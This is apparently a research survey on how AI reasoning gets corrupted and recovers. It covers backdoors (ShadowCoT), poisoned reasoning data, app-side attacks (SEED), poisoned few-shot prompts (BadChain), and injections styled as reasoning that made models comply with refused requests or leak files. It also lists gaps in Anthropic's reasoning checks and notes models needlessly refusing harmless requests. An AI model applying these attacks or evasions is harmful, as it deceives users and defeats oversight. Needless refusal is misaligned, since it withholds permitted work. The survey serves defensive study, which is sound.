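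Models don't always notice even a plain contradiction in altered reasoning. *Process or Result?* (2025) left the steps of a calculation correct and changed only the final result. Reasoning models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, had difficulty noticing the error even when told to scrutinise the reasoning.

### Recovery without a report

A model can correct a claim because it contradicts the question, whether the model or an outsider wrote that claim. It can therefore fix an inserted error without working out who wrote it.

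In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weight models answer simple factual questions while a program replaced every "the" with an unrelated word as soon as the model wrote it. When the question was about the capital of Australia and the replacement was "canoe", Gemma 4 31B wrote, "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "rowboat" as if the mistake were its own.

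Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher when a model gave a word a lower probability. It rose after the swaps in all 19 models, so the swaps affected every model's predictions. Depending on the model, 12% to 48% of replies still gave the correct answer and 1% to 46% remarked on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that explained the oddity usually called it a typo, a joke or an error in the user's question. The test is harsh because the program also garbled any attempt to explain the swaps. Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the strange word.

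Stronger closed models can do better when asked directly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster video games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then started the model's reasoning with an argument for the other choice. A preference has no correct answer, so the closest a model can come to recovering is to return to its usual choice.

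Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 49% of cases. In about half of these, it then answered that the inserted reasoning was its own. In another 11% of all cases, it identified the reasoning as foreign but still followed it. Across eight models, detecting the insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08).

Flagging inserted reasoning and resisting it also seem to depend on different cues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. In every model, resistance depended strongly on whether the argument opposed the model's usual choice. For Claude, the researchers had to imitate a reasoning section inside the visible reply, which may have looked less natural.

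Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged unaltered text in the main test, and under the most explicit prompting it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B can also report a prefilled answer when asked, by comparing it with an internal record of the answer it was about to give. But when Wang, Mahajan and colleagues replaced one of a model's earlier replies in a conversation and asked it to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever said unprompted that something was wrong, and they rarely did. A model's failure to object is therefore weak evidence that nobody has altered the transcript.

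### Training a model against itself

Li and colleagues aim to train models directly to recover from corrupted reasoning. Their method, guided adversarial self-play (GASP), uses the same weights with different prompts for two roles. The polluter corrupts part of a correct trace, and the agent has to solve the problem despite the corruption.

Training uses mathematics problems that the original model solved four times out of four, so that a failure probably comes from the corruption. The procedure for each problem is:

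1. The model writes a correct trace.
2. The software cuts the trace at the start, or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and takes roughly the next 10% as a window.
3. The polluter rewrites the window so that it reads naturally but contains a false statement. If the trace adds 42 and 14 to get 56, the polluter might change the total to 54.
4. The agent sees the question, the trace up to the cut and the corrupted window. It never sees the original window or what followed it, and it has to continue to an answer.

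If $a$ is the agent's final answer and $a^*$ is the correct one, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{agent}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{polluter}} = 1 - R_{\text{agent}}$$

The polluter earns its reward only when the agent fails. Training alternates between five updates to the agent and five to the polluter, so the corruptions should get harder as the agent improves. The agent's prompt contains no advice to look for errors.

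The difficulty is getting started. The training algorithm, called GRPO, samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same corrupted problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model recovers with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. Li and colleagues used groups of 64, so if $p$ is 0.001, only about 6% of groups contain a success. A single success among 64 attempts gets $A_i = \sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$, while each failure gets about −0.13, so the update can strongly reinforce one lucky attempt, including any irrelevant quirks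 in how it was written.

Li and colleagues add an imitation step to make successes more common. They show the model both the correct and the corrupted window and ask for a repair of one to four sentences. They then train the model to write this repair when it can see only the corrupted version. With $q$ for the question, $c$ for the trace up to the cut, $w$ for the corrupted window and $f$ for the repair, the agent's training objective becomes

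$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \log \pi(f \mid q, c, w)$$

The second term rewards the model for giving the repair a high probability. Its weight $\lambda$ is small (0.07, or 0.04 for the largest model) and falls to zero by the end of training.

A stronger model could write these repairs instead, but Li and colleagues argue that repairs in the model's own words are easier to learn from. In their derivation, the improvement from one small update is roughly proportional to

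$$\pi(f \mid q, c, w)\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi(f \mid q, c, w) \rVert^2$$

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the repair before training, and the second measures how strongly training on the repair changes the model's weights. If the second factor is about equal for two repairs, the more probable one helps more. That assumption is doubtful, because improbable text usually produces larger gradients, but the experiments are consistent with the conclusion. On the main test, the four trained models recovered 34% to 44% of the time when they had no repairs to imitate, 53% to 67% when trained on repairs written by GPT-5, and 96% to 99% when trained on their own repairs. Training on GPT-5's repairs also changed the models' internal representations more than training on their own did, and it reduced accuracy more on an unrelated question-answering test.

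The imitation step should make silent correction more common, because the repair has to read as though the model saw only the corrupted text and can't mention that another version existed. GASP trains models to fix a bad step but gives them no practice in reporting that someone put it there.

### Before and after GASP

Li and colleagues trained four open-weight models and tested them on GSM8K's school-level word problems. GPT-5 wrote the corruptions. The main test used only problems that a model solved in all four attempts without corruption. In the error-finding test, the model had to identify the first wrong step in someone else's solution and explain the mistake. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

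| Model | Right answer after corruption, problems solved reliably | Right answer after corruption, whole benchmark | Finds and explains the first error, problems solved reliably | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% → 95.6% | 9.8% → 78.5% | 12.1% → 87.4% | 58.7% → 70.3% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% → 98.6% | 10.2% → 79.7% | 13.8% → 90.2% | 67.9% → 72.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% → 98.2% | 8.9% → 81.2% | 15.4% → 92.8% | 77.2% → 82.9% |
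| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% → 98.7% | 7.2% → 85.7% | 18.2% → 95.1% | 84.9% → 93.7% |

These are huge gains, but the starting scores are surprisingly low. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered on 82% of mathematics problems after an early wrong step, compared with 12% here. GPT-5's corruptions fill a tenth of the trace and may be more persuasive, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. A length limit may also contribute, because recovery takes extra tokens and Li and colleagues capped continuations at 1,024 tokens during training. If the tests used the same cap, some of the untrained models' failures may have been unfinished attempts, and part of the gain may come from learning to write shorter continuations.

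The starting scores also seem to conflict with the claim that successes are scarce. At a recovery rate of 12%, a group of 64 attempts would almost always include at least one success. The claim may still be true during training, because the 12% is an average that could include many problems on which the model never recovers, and because the training problems were harder than the test problems.

On the whole benchmark, both 1.5B models scored higher with a corrupted window than on the ordinary test, probably because the correct reasoning before the window gave them part of the solution. These scores are therefore an imperfect measure of repair.

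### Corruptions unlike those in training

GPT-5 wrote the corruptions in the test but none of those that the GASP models trained on, so the gain extends to corruptions from a different author. Li and colleagues also trained versions of the models with GPT-5 as the polluter. These versions scored 74% to 83% on the whole benchmark, slightly worse than the models trained against their own polluter (79% to 86%), even though they had trained on corruptions by the same author as the test. Models trained with a polluter that never learned scored only 23% to 40%. The quality of the corruptions evidently matters a great deal, but the good results with GPT-5 suggest that a strong polluter need not adapt to the agent.

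The test corruptions still resembled the training ones, occupying the same kind of window at the same four positions in otherwise correct traces. Other tests differed more from the training data. On reworded GSM8K questions, training raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy from 33.3% to 64.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.6% to 89.8%. Training used only mathematics, but the models also got better at finding and explaining errors in code. Across all the coding problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rose from 2.9% to 16.9% and Qwen3-4B from 5.1% to 29.8%.

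The results were weakest on the models' own mistakes. Li and colleagues showed each model a problem with its own wrong solution and asked for a correction. Training raised the success rate from 0.2% to 6.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 4.2% to 10.7% for Qwen3-8B. The low scores partly reflect a lack of mathematical skill, since the models could not solve these problems to begin with. But mistakes in practice will often be of this kind, and a near-perfect score on planted errors is little evidence that a model can correct them.

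*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses natural mistakes, which are probably closer to what happens in ordinary use than a false sum inserted into a correct trace. It trains a model to continue from the openings of its own failed attempts, and reports better recovery from early errors. The test supplies the first 10% to 90% of a wrong solution and samples 32 continuations from each opening. It uses 131 problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once.

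Li and colleagues did not report a test with long passages about another question, which caused many models to fail in Li and Goyal's experiments. GASP's polluter writes only false statements, so the training gives no direct practice with such passages.

### Training on written corrections

Another approach is to write traces that go wrong and are then corrected, and train a model to imitate them. *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for safety. It addresses reasoning that starts by recognising a request as harmful but gradually shifts to helping, or starts by helping with a harmless request but shifts to refusing.

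They took existing traces that handled a request well and had a stronger model insert a bad turn followed by a correction:

$$c_{\text{adv}} = (c_{1:k},\; c_{\text{bad}},\; c_{\text{corr}},\; c_{k+1:n})$$

Here $c_{1:k}$ is the original trace up to step $k$, and $c_{k+1:n}$ is the rest. Of the 1,000 training examples, 800 contained a temptation to comply with a harmful request and 200 contained a needless hesitation over a harmless one. The model learns to produce the entire sequence, including the bad turn, whereas GASP's agent learns to write only what comes after the corruption.

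As a test, Zhu and colleagues took 150 traces that were heading for a refusal and had another model add a thought that turned them towards compliance. A 7B model from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave a harmful response to 75% of these before training and 9% after. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 30% to 9%. Training on the same number of examples from STAR-1, a set of flawless refusals, reduced the rates to 55% and 13% respectively. This is good evidence that practice with corrections helped the 7B model, but for Qwen3-4B the difference between the two training sets is only about six traces. The inserted thoughts also closely resembled the temptations in the training data.

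AdvChain's models refused fewer harmless requests than models given most other safety training. On one set, the original 7B model refused 17%, the AdvChain version 18%, and the STAR-1 version 42%. So the hesitation examples avoided most of the needless refusals that safety training usually adds. Scores in mathematics and coding changed by no more than about two points. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their examples depend on the model that wrote them, and that they tested corrections only within a single turn of conversation.

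*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) is closer to GASP. It starts a model's reasoning with a flawed argument taken from another model, then uses reinforcement learning to reward a good final response. Some of the arguments favor answering harmful requests and others favor refusing harmless ones, so a model cannot succeed by always refusing. Unlike GASP's polluter, the model that supplies the arguments does not learn from the failures it causes.

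Corrections matter in training like AdvChain's because imitating errors alone lowers accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained models on GSM8K solutions with uncorrected errors, and accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8% as the corruption got worse. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60%, the same level as when the initial training used correct solutions. Starting with just eight wrong three-line solutions before reinforcement learning led to 69% accuracy, compared with 35% for reinforcement learning alone. Misra and colleagues infer that imitation mainly teaches a model how to lay out a solution, and that reinforcement learning can then find reasoning that works.

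## How can an outsider corrupt a model's reasoning?

In the experiments so far, the researchers ran the models themselves or wrote the prompts, so they could put a false step wherever they liked. An outsider first needs access. The most demanding published attacks require control of the model's weights and the software that runs it. Others require the attacker to add to the model's training data, or to have access to the service that passes messages between the user and the model. The least demanding require only that the model read some text the attacker supplies, and these are probably the hardest for a provider to block.

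### Control of the model

*ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put backdoors into four small open-weight models: Llama-2-7B, Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When a chosen phrase appears in a question, the model writes fluent reasoning that contains a mistake and ends in a wrong answer. On questions without the phrase, Mistral-7B averaged 88.8% over four benchmarks, compared with 89.1% before the change, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

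The headline success rate of 94.4% is the best single result, for Mistral-7B on algebra problems, and that model averaged 88.4% over the four benchmarks. Every wrong answer after the trigger counts as a success, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, and the unaltered Mistral-7B already got about 11% wrong. Some figures are also inconsistent, such as the success rate for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, which is 77.4% in one comparison and 91.1% in another.

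The backdoors were fairly specific to the task, though a little of their effect carried over to other tasks. A version of Mistral-7B with a backdoor for one benchmark answered 21% to 33% of triggered questions wrongly on the other three. Its normal error rate on those three was 8% to 14%.

This attack requires extra code that checks for the trigger and alters the model's internal calculations while it answers, so tampering with the weights file is not enough. The attacker must control the software that runs the model, or persuade the victim to run the attacker's version. Someone with that control could change the answers in many simpler ways, but this attack leaves the reasoning looking normal. Three automatic detectors flagged only 12% of the corrupted outputs on average. In some cases, mostly on easier problems, the visible steps were all correct and only the final answer was wrong.

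### Control of some training examples

An attacker without access to the victim's software might still publish a corrupted dataset and wait for someone to train on it. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tested a version of this attack that changes only the reasoning in the altered examples. The questions and final answers stay correct because a developer can check those most easily.

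Each altered example treats one problem as if it were equivalent to another. In one example, the problem asks for the last three digits of a factorial, but the reasoning shifts to finding the last three digits of a product of Fibonacci numbers. Other examples link the Fibonacci problem to a third problem, and the third to a fourth. The backdoor is split across the dataset, so no single example contains the whole diversion. The trigger is the problem itself, so the attacker does not have to add anything to the user's question.

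Foerster and colleagues trained a 32B Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and up to 210 altered ones, then asked it 400 questions about the four problems. With the most altered examples, 64% of the reasoning traces ended up on the wrong problem, but only 14% of the answers did. The model answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 73% with the fewest altered examples, when no traces were diverted. This drop of about five points may understate the damage a little, because several of the problems have the answer 0 for many inputs, so solving the wrong one can still produce the right number.

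Two sets of coding problems gave similar results: 41% and 36% of traces were diverted, but only 9% and 8% of answers were. Splitting the backdoor also made it unreliable. Traces rarely followed two links in a row, and at most 3% went from the first problem all the way to the fourth.

Foerster and colleagues describe this as an emergent form of robustness, since the model often recovers before it answers. But it rarely recovered by spotting the error. The model explicitly debated the mismatch in only 17 of 680 traces, and in one of these it still settled on the wrong problem. Much more often, it left the error uncorrected and simply answered the original question. Foerster and colleagues suspect that the marker separating the trace from the answer acts as a switch, because when the model produced extra markers by mistake, its reasoning tended to change direction at each one.

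The training itself probably explains much of this recovery. Every altered example paired wrong reasoning with a right answer, which, as Foerster and colleagues acknowledge, encourages the model to ignore the reasoning. In a further test, they also made the answers wrong in the examples for the last link in the chain and left the other examples unchanged. The model then gave a diverted answer to 84% of test questions for that link, while the rate for the other links stayed at about 14%. Zhao and colleagues' training examples also ended in wrong answers, which helps explain why their attack changed answers so much more often. Reasoning therefore seems to offer some protection against an attacker who leaves the answers correct to avoid inspection, but not much against one who changes them too.

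Altered reasoning is hard to detect by inspection. Foerster and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 look for logical inconsistencies in the training data. It flagged 64% of the altered examples in one of the coding sets, but also 44% of the untouched ones, because genuine reasoning is full of false starts. Standard tests also did little to reveal the tampering. The model trained on the most altered mathematics examples scored slightly higher than the clean model on a graduate-level science test and a 500-question mathematics test. It scored lower on a competition test, but that test has only 30 questions.

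### Control of the service in between

Many people use a language model through an app that writes the prompt and displays the reply. In *Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe SEED, an attack that a dishonest app could carry out. The app gives the model the first steps of a solution, including an error, has the model continue from there, and shows the user both parts as one piece of reasoning. The app doesn't need access to the model's weights or have to change the user's question.

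The experiments covered Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o, using 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. One version of the attack changes a single reasoning step. The other supplies the reasoning from a slightly different problem and that problem's answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on a multiple-choice test of common sense when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Model | GSM8K, no attack | GSM8K, one step changed | GSM8K, steps from another problem | Common sense, no attack | Common sense, one step changed | Common sense, steps from another problem |
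|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 79.1% | 62.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 59.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.1% | 67.6% | 50.9% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.0% | 18.0% | 8.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 78.4% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 70.8% | 35.4% |

GPT-4o resisted fairly well on GSM8K, but its score on the common-sense questions halved when the opening came from another problem. This may be because a model can redo a sum from the figures in the question, while a common-sense question gives it less to check against. Models were also easier to mislead on questions they normally got wrong. On competition mathematics, the second version of the attack changed 29% of GPT-4o's answers to questions it normally got right and 64% of its answers to the others.

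On competition mathematics, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B sometimes resisted the attack better when they were given most of the reasoning. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models then spend more effort reviewing the earlier steps than continuing from them. But telling a model to review its work reduced the attack's success rate by no more than 10%.

These models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Newer models may do better, since GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost little or no accuracy in Aravindan and Kejriwal's similar test. Peng and colleagues' results also appear to contain at least one copying error, because an older method used for comparison has the same four accuracy figures under both Mistral-7B and GPT-4o. The table's Mistral figure also raises a question about ShadowCoT, since Zhao and colleagues report 92.1% on GSM8K for their unattacked Mistral-7B, 40 points higher than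 Peng and colleagues measured. A different version or additional training might explain some of this gap, but the gap is very large.

An app in this position could change the final answer before showing it to the user. SEED instead produces a complete solution that supports the wrong answer, which is harder to notice. Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems came from a tampered prompt. It flagged at most about 5% of its own attacked solutions, but up to 42% of Mistral-7B's. Twenty doctoral students in computer science gave broadly similar judgements.

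### Control of the prompt

An attacker who can change the prompt but not the displayed reply has fewer options. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack of this kind, from when users commonly put a few worked examples before a question to improve the model's reasoning. The attacker might supply ready-made prompts or intercept messages on their way to the model. The attacker adds a trigger phrase and an extra step, such as multiplying the result by 2.1, to some of the examples. When the phrase also appears in the user's question, the model adds the same step to its own solution.

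Across six benchmarks, the attack succeeded 77% of the time on Llama2, 85% on GPT-3.5, 87% on PaLM2 and 97% on GPT-4. An attack counted as successful if the extra step appeared and affected the response. The models gave the exact answer the attacker wanted less often, because they first had to solve the problem correctly. On competition mathematics, GPT-4 gave that answer about 47% of the time with ordinary step-by-step prompting. When Xiang and colleagues changed the answers in the examples but left out the extra step, the success rate never rose above 18.3%.

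The strongest model was the most vulnerable to BadChain, while GPT-4o was among the hardest to mislead with SEED in Peng and colleagues' tests. SEED works when a model overlooks a mistake, whereas BadChain relies on the model to follow a consistent pattern it has been shown, which stronger models do better. When asked, GPT-4 could explain what the trigger phrase meant.

Xiang and colleagues tested a defence that scrambles the words within the examples' reasoning. It cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on GSM8K from 97.0% to 0.4%, but GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell from 91.2% to 53.5%. They conclude that such defences are ineffective. This conclusion is fair for mathematics, but on two common-sense benchmarks the same defence reduced the success rate to 5% or less while lowering accuracy by only about 4 points.

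BadChain is now mainly of historical interest. Reasoning models write out their steps without being shown how, so fewer prompts need worked examples. The extra step that BadChain inserts is also easy to see. GPT-4o flagged more than 99% of BadChain solutions in Peng and colleagues' detection test.

### Text that sounds like reasoning

For the remaining route, the attacker only needs the model to read something they wrote, such as a message or a web page. In principle, a model can tell such text apart from its own reasoning, because the software around it wraps each piece of text in tags that give its role: standing instructions, user message, model's reasoning, model's reply or tool result. Developers train models to treat these roles differently, so that a model acts on a user's request, for example, but not on a command in a web page.

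Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models represent these roles internally in the way the tags intend. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. To train the probes, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag. The words were identical in every version, so a probe could learn to distinguish the roles only from the effect of the tags. For each token $t$, with internal activations $h_t$, the probe gives the probability that the token belongs to the model's reasoning:

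$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reading of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the replies. The reasoning's reading was still 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being the user's text.

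The result without tags is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe must still divide its probability among the five roles. The result with user tags is more striking, because the text was clearly labeled as coming from the user and the label made almost no difference. The model seems to represent "this has the reasoning tag" and "this sounds like reasoning" in much the same way, and to follow the style when the two conflict.

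The gardening result comes from one conversation and one model, but Ye and colleagues also tested user messages from 200 real conversations. They put the users' words inside tool tags, as if the text had come from a web page. In gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the probes still gave these words a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, and at most 20% of being a tool's.

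Ye and colleagues also showed that outside text written to resemble a model's reasoning could make six OpenAI models comply with requests they otherwise almost always refused. The probe readings helped predict when this would happen. When the researchers reworded the same arguments so they no longer sounded like the model's reasoning, the average reading fell from 79% to 29%, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In a separate test, they made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file. The agent obeyed 2% of the commands that the probe rated least likely to be the user's and 70% of those it rated most likely.

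This is good evidence that style affects whether a model acts on outside text, but it doesn't show whether style matters for text already in the reasoning channel. In Wang, Mahajan and colleagues' tests, the style of inserted reasoning had little consistent effect on whether models followed it. The two results may be compatible, because Wang, Mahajan and colleagues' text still sounded like reasoning, though another model's, while Ye and colleagues removed the reasoning style from outside text. Ye and colleagues also probed only models of 20B to 120B parameters, so larger models might distinguish the roles more clearly.

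### How providers protect the reasoning channel

Providers of closed models can at least stop customers from writing directly into the model's reasoning. Anthropic used to let developers write the start of Claude's reply, but its 2025 guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, ruled this out when extended thinking was on. According to Anthropic's current developer page *Thinking*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject any request that ends with a partly written reply, whether or not the model is reasoning.

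Anthropic also protects reasoning that passes through the developer's software. After each tool call, the software has to send the whole conversation back, but the developer never receives Claude's raw reasoning. The software gets a summary or an empty field, plus an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which it must return unchanged. Anthropic's servers use this copy to check that Claude wrote the reasoning. If the readable field was empty, the servers ignore anything the developer adds to it.

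A newer check, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, accepts a block of reasoning only if the standing instructions, the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote it. If any of them has changed, the servers return an error or drop the reasoning. According to a support article with the same title, the check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced the check to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, so any protection against corrupted reasoning is a side benefit.

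These measures prevent the most direct attacks. A customer can no longer pass off an invented step as part of Claude's reasoning or, on the covered models, move a genuine block into a different conversation. They also block the simplest form of SEED, in which the model continues a reply that the app has started.

A dishonest app can still put flawed steps in the user's message and ask Claude to finish the solution. It can edit earlier messages if it accepts losing the reasoning that came after them. It can also change what the user sees, because Anthropic checks the reasoning only when it is sent back to Anthropic's servers. Poisoned worked examples also pass the check if they are in the prompt from the start and don't change. So does any other outside text that the model reads as ordinary input, including planted memories and altered messages from other agents.

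None of this applies to open-weight models. Nor would a signature help against a backdoor, since the model really did write the corrupted trace.

When Claude reads a planted instruction and then reasons from it, the reasoning is also genuine and its signature is valid. Anthropic's documentation accounts for this by advising developers who delete injected text from a conversation to delete all the reasoning that follows it too. It also advises them to put a file only in tool results if the user would not expect Claude to trust it. That advice depends on the model respecting the tool tag, which the four models in Ye and colleagues' broader check often failed to do. Ye and colleagues did not probe any Claude model, so it is unclear how well the advice works for Claude.

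## How do errors and planted content persist in an agent's work?

A wrong step early in a long task can leave a wrong value that the agent carries forward, and may also make new mistakes more likely. If the agent has a memory, the effects can reach later tasks.

### A running total

To find out whether old mistakes cause new ones, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and reports the result:

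$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t]$$

Here $k_t$ is the word at turn $t$, $D[k_t]$ is its number and $S_t$ is the total. The task provides both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so any failure is in carrying out the steps.

Seven open-weight models, Qwen3 from 4B to 32B and Gemma 3 from 4B to 27B, answered without writing any reasoning first. All except the two 4B models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

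The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, so one mistake did not make later turns count as wrong. If a model wrongly has a total of 40 and adds 7 to get 47, that turn counts as correct.

Accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, although the text stayed about the same length. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. A model learns to predict likely text, and after a page of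 wrong totals, another is fairly likely.

Larger models were better at handling long tasks, but not at handling errors in their history. Three models with more than 200B parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all without thinking) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, including patterns of mistakes.

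Thinking mode removed the effect in Qwen3 models. When they wrote a reasoning trace before each answer, they were equally accurate whatever the share of errors in their earlier answers, even when all of them were wrong. This fits with QwQ-32B's recovery from five wrong steps in von Recum and colleagues' tests. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. Reinforcement learning may have protected the thinking models by making them aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. Their traces also never referred back to their earlier answers, which may also have protected them. If they avoided the errors mainly by ignoring those answers, we should expect less protection on tasks where an agent has to build on its earlier work.

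Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the last total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary, with mixed results. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the added text filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and shorter windows helped more. This works because the task is Markovian, meaning that the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. Many tasks lack this property. An agent booking the meeting with Dave would forget the date and time if it could see only its last tool call. A short window also cannot repair a total that is already wrong, because the window always includes the latest total.

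It is harder to say how common self-conditioning is in real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough, since they included cases such as an agent misjudging its progress because of its earlier output, and nobody tested whether the agent would have succeeded without the earlier errors.

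### Counting, adding and recognising

A single accuracy score can hide which part of a task has failed. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records and scored three parts separately. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code, and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the sum.

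Over 20 ledgers and 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted. Its error rate in handling the current record stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step, but its error rate in recognising duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Sometimes it failed to recognise a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier. Other times it mistook a new code for a duplicate, and these false alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error in the history, so self-conditioning is probably not the whole cause, although that comparison rests on very few errors.

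The model made no counting errors of its own, but it never corrected one that Serval planted. At about step 100, he changed the count in the model's own last line to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 ledgers, the model kept counting from the wrong number, so the recovery rate for this error in the two-state model was zero. The model was arguably following instructions, since its task was to carry the previous count forward, but the same is true of an agent that carries forward a wrong address or balance.

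Placing the correct count before every message fixed the problem within two steps in all 20 ledgers. In a harder test, Serval added irrelevant text to each message, which made the model miscount in 15 of 20 ledgers. Repeating the correct count each time prevented every counting error, while neutral filler of the same length left 19 of 20 ledgers with errors. A single reminder was much less reliable. In another set of runs, a reminder after the first mistake corrected the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 ledgers, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The reminder came from an experimenter who knew the right answer. A program could easily supply a count, but an agent often has no equally reliable source for the things it needs to remember.

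Text added to help a model can also cause errors. Listing the codes that had already appeared cut duplicate errors to about a quarter, but it made the counter fail in all 20 ledgers. This matters for agents with memory because every record they retrieve adds text. However, Serval tested only one family of small models on one artificial task, and a count that goes up by one is much easier to maintain than the running total in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

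### Altered plans in a robot

A wrong line of text can also change physical movements, at least in simulation. DeepThinkVLA is a 2.9-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. It takes a camera image and an instruction, writes a short plan, and then outputs ten movements before taking in a new image. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) changed the object named in the plan and left the instruction alone. For example, when the instruction was "turn on the stove", the altered plan might be about a box of cream cheese. An attacker would need to control the software between the written plan and the movements, but would not need access to the camera or the robot.

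On ten tabletop tasks, altering the model's plan reduced success from 97.3% to 76.5%, with 600 attempts in each condition. In the few failures that Trinh and colleagues inspected, the arm went for the object named in the altered plan. When they instead altered the instruction and let the model write its plan from it, success was 11.5%. Keeping the altered instruction but inserting the plan the model would have written for the original one raised success to 59.3%. The model was therefore acting on both its plan and the instruction.

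The effect depended heavily on the task. All ten tasks in this set take place in the same scene, so the model can identify the task only from words. In three other sets, where the scene shows more of the goal, altering the plan lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. Trinh and colleagues also altered the plan every time the model rewrote it, roughly every ten movements. They did not test whether a single altered plan would have lasting effects, and a model that writes a new plan from a new image might recover quickly. The way they inserted the text could also have caused part of the drop, but they did not measure its effect on success separately.

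### From an email to a later action

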